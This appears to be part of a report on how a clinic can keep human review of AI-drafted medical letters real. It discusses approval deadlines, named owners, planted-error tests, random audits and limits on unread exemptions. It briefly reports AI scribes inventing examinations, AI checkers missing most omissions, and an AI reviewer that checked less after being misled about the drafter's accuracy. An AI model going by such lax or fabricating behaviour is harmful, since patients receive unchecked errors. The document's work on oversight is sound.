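A draft that is held by default until someone approves it needs a review deadline. If the deadline passes, the draft should go to someone else and stay unreleased, so that one person's absence doesn't count as approval. At the clinic, a draft that nobody has opened by the end of the next working day could go to a second named doctor and, if it is still unopened a day later, to a manager who can bring in more staff or switch off the drafting tool.

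Escalating overdue drafts to a second doctor catches the occasional forgotten draft, but it doesn't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. If 250 drafts a day missed their deadline, the second doctor would need 16.7 hours a day to read them and would soon be approving them in batches.

Holding drafts can also harm patients. After ten working days, 2,500 would be waiting. If staff reviewed the oldest first, a draft written the next morning would wait almost 17 working days. For an urgent cancer referral, that delay could easily be worse than a one-in-twenty chance of an error.

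So staff need to sort the queue by urgency, and the clinic has to decide in advance what happens to each kind of document if nobody can check it in time. A doctor could telephone the hospital, or the clinic could send the draft clearly marked as unchecked, which would still release it but wouldn't imply that anyone had approved it.

Bara would require every AI output to have a named human owner before it passes to another team. The owner doesn't have to read everything, since checking that the monitoring worked may be enough for outputs that need little supervision. Naming an owner prevents the reviewer, the manager and the supplier from each assuming that somebody else is responsible.

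Bara argues that nobody has enough incentive to maintain quality if accountability rests with a "process". This is plausible, but Bara has not tested the framework in the field. The closest experimental support is Srinivasan's finding that AI agents built safer software when one of them was the named safety lead. The clinic should pick a human owner who can both add reviewers and stop the letters, because an owner without those powers would only be the person to blame.

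### Approving one exact version

Software can tie an approval to one version of a document by using a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any character in the document changes. The software records the fingerprint when a reviewer approves a draft, and it sends the document only if the fingerprint still matches.

This control would address the failures in the two judges' chambers and in Barry Leff's office, where an unreviewed draft went out in place of a reviewed one. Hopkins recommends it for public bodies for that reason in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. The London summariser would also have needed separate "save" and "approve" actions. Otherwise the software would have attached the approval to the uncorrected summary.

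When approval is tied to a document's fingerprint, staff have to approve the document again after every change, even a comma. If that happens often, they'll stop checking, so the software should show them only the changed words. The fingerprint should also cover the recipient, because a correct letter sent to the wrong patient is still an error. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the reviewer read the text.

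### Checking against an independent source

Hopkins describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a court case in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never worked on them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber. They would have learned very little from rereading the first transcript.

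Reviewers at the clinic likewise need the recording, the referral letter or the test result beside the draft. The best evidence for this comes from Zhou's study, where the transcriptionists had the recordings and removed most of the serious errors, although they were also specialists at the task. Hom, an internal auditor, opens every source an AI tool cites and recalculates any figure that will go into a decision or report.

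Making sources easy to reach saves time on checks. Suppose software linked each sentence in a note to the matching moment in the recording, and this cut a check to two minutes without reducing accuracy. Staff could then read 300 drafts a day. They would miss six errors in those drafts, and five more would go out in unread drafts, for a total of 11 instead of 15.5.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a reason to make checking easier rather than make the AI system slightly better. In its mathematical model, a sensible worker spends less time checking each draft as drafts improve, and the two effects cancel out. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI system is so good that checking is no longer worth the effort. Making checking easier lowers that share. The model describes ideal workers, so nobody should expect real ones to follow it exactly.

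In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI system could do the comparison on clinical notes. Their separate audit of three commercial AI scribes had found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of 565 notes, and two of the products had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

The test used 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, and AI models scored each note against the transcript. When the error was something added or altered, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on the task setup. They did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs when the error was an omission, where guessing would give 50 percent.

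Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to look for. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the sound ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found the same weakness in AI tools that checked ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. Together the tools caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could be numerous when several tools check the same document.

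If all 20 of the clinic's faulty drafts had omissions, a checker with those rates would flag about 7 of them and 24 sound drafts. About a quarter of the flagged drafts would then be faulty, compared with a twentieth of all drafts, so staff should read the flagged drafts first. The clinic would have to recalibrate the checker on its own notes, because the settings from the test pairs did not carry over to the commercial products. The checker also misses most omissions, so the clinic should not treat an unflagged draft as approved.

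Human reviewers could also list the diagnosis, drugs, doses and follow-up from the recording before they open the draft. It is less clear whether they need to, because doctors in a planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### Batch limits and time logs

The clinic can prevent batch sign-off by making staff open and approve drafts one at a time, with a limit of 15 an hour. Laboratories set similar limits for people who examine cell samples for signs of cancer. In a public comment, Roberson (2012) quotes the US rule, which caps each person at 100 slides in 24 hours. A supervisor must also set each person's own limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a cap of 80 gynaecological slides over a working day of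 at least eight hours, or six minutes per slide.

Because a cap can turn into a quota, the US rule forbids laboratories from using 100 slides as a performance target. Roberson also points out that the cap dates from before automated screening, so a clinic should reconsider its own limit when its tools change.

Session length also matters. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. A clinic can't infer from this when people reading medical letters get tired, but it could find out by comparing how many planted errors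 they catch early and late in a session.

Time logs are useful mainly for spotting approvals made too quickly for a real review, like Cigna's. They can't confirm that a slower review was any good, as Beck's experiment showed.

Approval patterns can also suggest whether reviewers are checking drafts. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises regulators' advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. A reviewer at the clinic who catches 60 percent of errors will find an error in about 3 percent of drafts, so the chance of approving 100 in a row without finding any is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A run like that is a good reason to look at the reviewer's work, but with several reviewers, a careful one will sometimes have such a run by chance.

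Staff could instead skim all 400 drafts for 90 seconds each. If each further minute of searching has the same chance of finding an error not yet found, as Lijo assumes, a check that catches 60 percent of errors in four minutes catches 29 percent in 90 seconds. Staff would then catch 5.8 errors a day, compared with 4.5 from reading 150 drafts properly. But if the first half minute of each check goes on opening the draft and finding the source, skimming catches only 4.6. Skimming also puts a reviewer's approval on about 15 faulty drafts a day instead of three, which may make later readers less careful.

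Research on searching images suggests that disabling the "approve" button for a few minutes, so that staff have to read, won't do much. Chen and Howe report that a forced delay can help in easy searches, where people answer "nothing there" out of habit, but that longer search times did not reduce misses in a difficult search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and working in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short periods when targets were common and telling people how they had done.

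Reading letters is a different task, but staff can get used to waiting, as they do to clicking. If the clinic wants an extra step, it could ask the reviewer to enter a fact that only the source contains, such as the dose the doctor said aloud. That step should come before approval, not before an objection, because Beck found that people tend to object less when objecting takes extra work.

Staff can game any of these measures. Someone can leave a draft open without reading it, or change a comma so that the log shows an edit. If managers reward long reading times, staff will keep drafts open longer whether or not they are reading them, so the clinic needs to measure the errors themselves.

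### Planting errors

In a seeded error test, an organisation places known errors among real outputs and measures how many its reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of real luggage. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

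In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how many projected threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, using about 1.2 million projections and the responses of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projections per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That's acceptable for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 projections in half a year.

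The projection scores predicted how well screeners did in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to get actual prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost one and a half times the odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79 percent on average, than of the projected ones. Someone who catches 90 percent of planted errors therefore may not catch 90 percent of real ones.

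This may be partly because some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third showed a technical flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot fakes may get better at the test without getting better at finding bombs.

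The clinic should therefore plant errors copied from mistakes it has found in real notes, such as a plausible but wrong expansion of an abbreviation. An invented hospital in "Health City" would be too easy to catch. The clinic should also replace errors that nearly everyone catches, because it can't tell reviewers apart when their scores are all close to 100 percent.

Suppose it plants three errors a day among the 150 drafts that staff read. After 17 working days it will have planted about 50. If staff catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of:

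1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The true catch rate is thus probably between about 46 and 74 percent, so staff miss between two and four of the 7.5 faulty drafts they read each day. That range is narrow enough to judge the workflow but not individual reviewers. If five reviewers share the 50 planted errors equally, each gets ten, and one who catches six could have a true rate between about 30 and 85 percent.

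It's less clear that planting errors makes people better reviewers. Chen and Howe cite a luggage experiment in which people missed four times as many targets when 1 percent of images contained one as when half did. Making errors more common ought to help, then. Chen and Howe tested this idea with volunteers who searched for a letter or a fuzzy disc, imitating breast screening. In one condition, two people examined every image. In the other, only one person did, and the researchers used the time saved to add many images that all contained a target.

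The added targets led people to report more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. Two other studies, of cytologists and baggage screeners, did find such an improvement after short bursts of frequent targets, so the evidence is mixed. In the clinic, more false alarms would mean that staff needlessly change or delay more correct drafts.

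Planting errors in medical documents is dangerous, so the software must block an altered draft from going out even if the reviewer approves it, and restore the correct text afterwards. Staff should know that the clinic plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, lists a similar exercise as an option, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree.

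### Estimating what got through

A clinic that keeps its raw drafts can have software compare them with the final versions, as Yesil recommends, at little cost beyond secure storage. Combined with the results from the planted errors, this comparison can help estimate how many errors staff missed, which it can't show on its own. If staff correct material errors in 4.5 drafts a day and catch 60 percent of errors, the 150 drafts they read must contain about 4.5 ÷ 0.6 = 7.5 errors. Catch rates from 46 to 74 percent would put the total between about 6 and 10. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, as they seem to be at airports.

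Random audits avoid that problem. Someone who did not review the documents draws a random sample of those already sent and compares each with its source. US rules on cervical smears similarly require laboratories to re-examine a tenth of the cases a screener has read as negative. Under guidance for inspectors, the screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will choose.

If an audit of 300 documents finds no errors, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At four minutes per document, the audit takes 20 hours, or an hour each workday for four weeks.

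This assumes the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 60 percent, as the ordinary reviewers do, can show only that the rate is below about 1.7 percent. Auditors therefore need more time per document than reviewers get, which raises the cost. An audit also happens after the document has gone out, so it can prompt a correction but cannot prevent the error.

The clinic should tell its reviewers what it finds. Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in drafts against company filings and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the drafts instead of none. People may react less strongly, but a reviewer who has heard only that the tool is "very accurate" has little reason to check carefully.

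### A written list of what may go out unread

The clinic's best option in the first table was to exempt 250 routine drafts. It needs to specify in writing, in advance, which kinds of document are exempt. Otherwise, busy staff will choose the exemptions themselves by leaving drafts unopened. Bara would allow the lightest supervision only for tasks that are well defined and easy to verify, where errors do little harm and the AI already has a long record. Appointment letters might qualify, but a summary of a hospital stay would not.

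How good the record has to be depends on the stakes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that was missed takes ten hours. With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are faulty. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is that low takes 352 checked drafts without an error. The calculation counts only working time, so a clinic should first exclude any kind of document in which an error could seriously hurt someone, however rare errors are.

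Even a category with a low error rate will often fail a test that allows no errors. The routine drafts in the first table had one error in 250, and a sample of 300 from such a category would contain at least one error about 70 percent of the time. If the clinic allows one error, it needs to audit about 475 drafts to show that the rate is below 1 percent. It should set the sample size and the permitted number of errors beforehand, because anyone who keeps drawing samples will eventually get one that passes.

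After that, Bara suggests auditing 20 percent of unread outputs, then reducing the share as evidence builds up. For the clinic, that initially means reviewing 50 drafts a day, which takes more than three hours, a third of all its reviewing time. Under Bara's approach, a task has to pass several rounds of review before it moves up to a level with less supervision, but any member of the team can move it back down without formal approval. The record of an exempt document should state that nobody reviewed it and name the rule that exempted it.

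### A protocol for the clinic

The steps below assume that the clinic audits 15 documents and plants three errors a day. This takes 72 minutes, so the clinic must either find that time or read 18 fewer drafts.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the reading time the drafts need with the time staff have. Add reviewers, cut drafts or exempt some until the two match. | Arithmetic, and evidence from patent offices that examiners with less time approve more |
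| 2. Name an owner for each kind of draft, with the power to stop it going out. | Reasoning, and an experiment on AI agents |
| 3. List the kinds of draft that may go out unread, and hold all others. | Long practice with laboratory results; reasoning for generated text |
| 4. Sort held drafts by urgency, with a deadline that passes each to another person and never releases it. | Reasoning |
| 5. Tie each approval to the exact text and recipient. | Reasoning from known failures |
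| 6. Give reviewers the source, and have them list the key facts before they read the draft. | Evidence from dictated notes for using the source; evidence only from AI checkers for listing facts first |
| 7. Approve drafts one at a time in short sessions, and use time logs only to find impossible speeds. | Some evidence from airports for short sessions; the exact limits are a guess |
| 8. Plant realistic errors and report the team's catch rate every month. | Good evidence from airports as a measurement; mixed evidence that it improves reviewing |
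| 9. Keep the raw drafts, compare them with the final versions, and audit a random sample of what went out. | Statistics for the audit; reasoning for the comparison |
| 10. Return an exempt kind of draft to full review after a serious error or a change to the AI system. | Reasoning, and laboratory practice |
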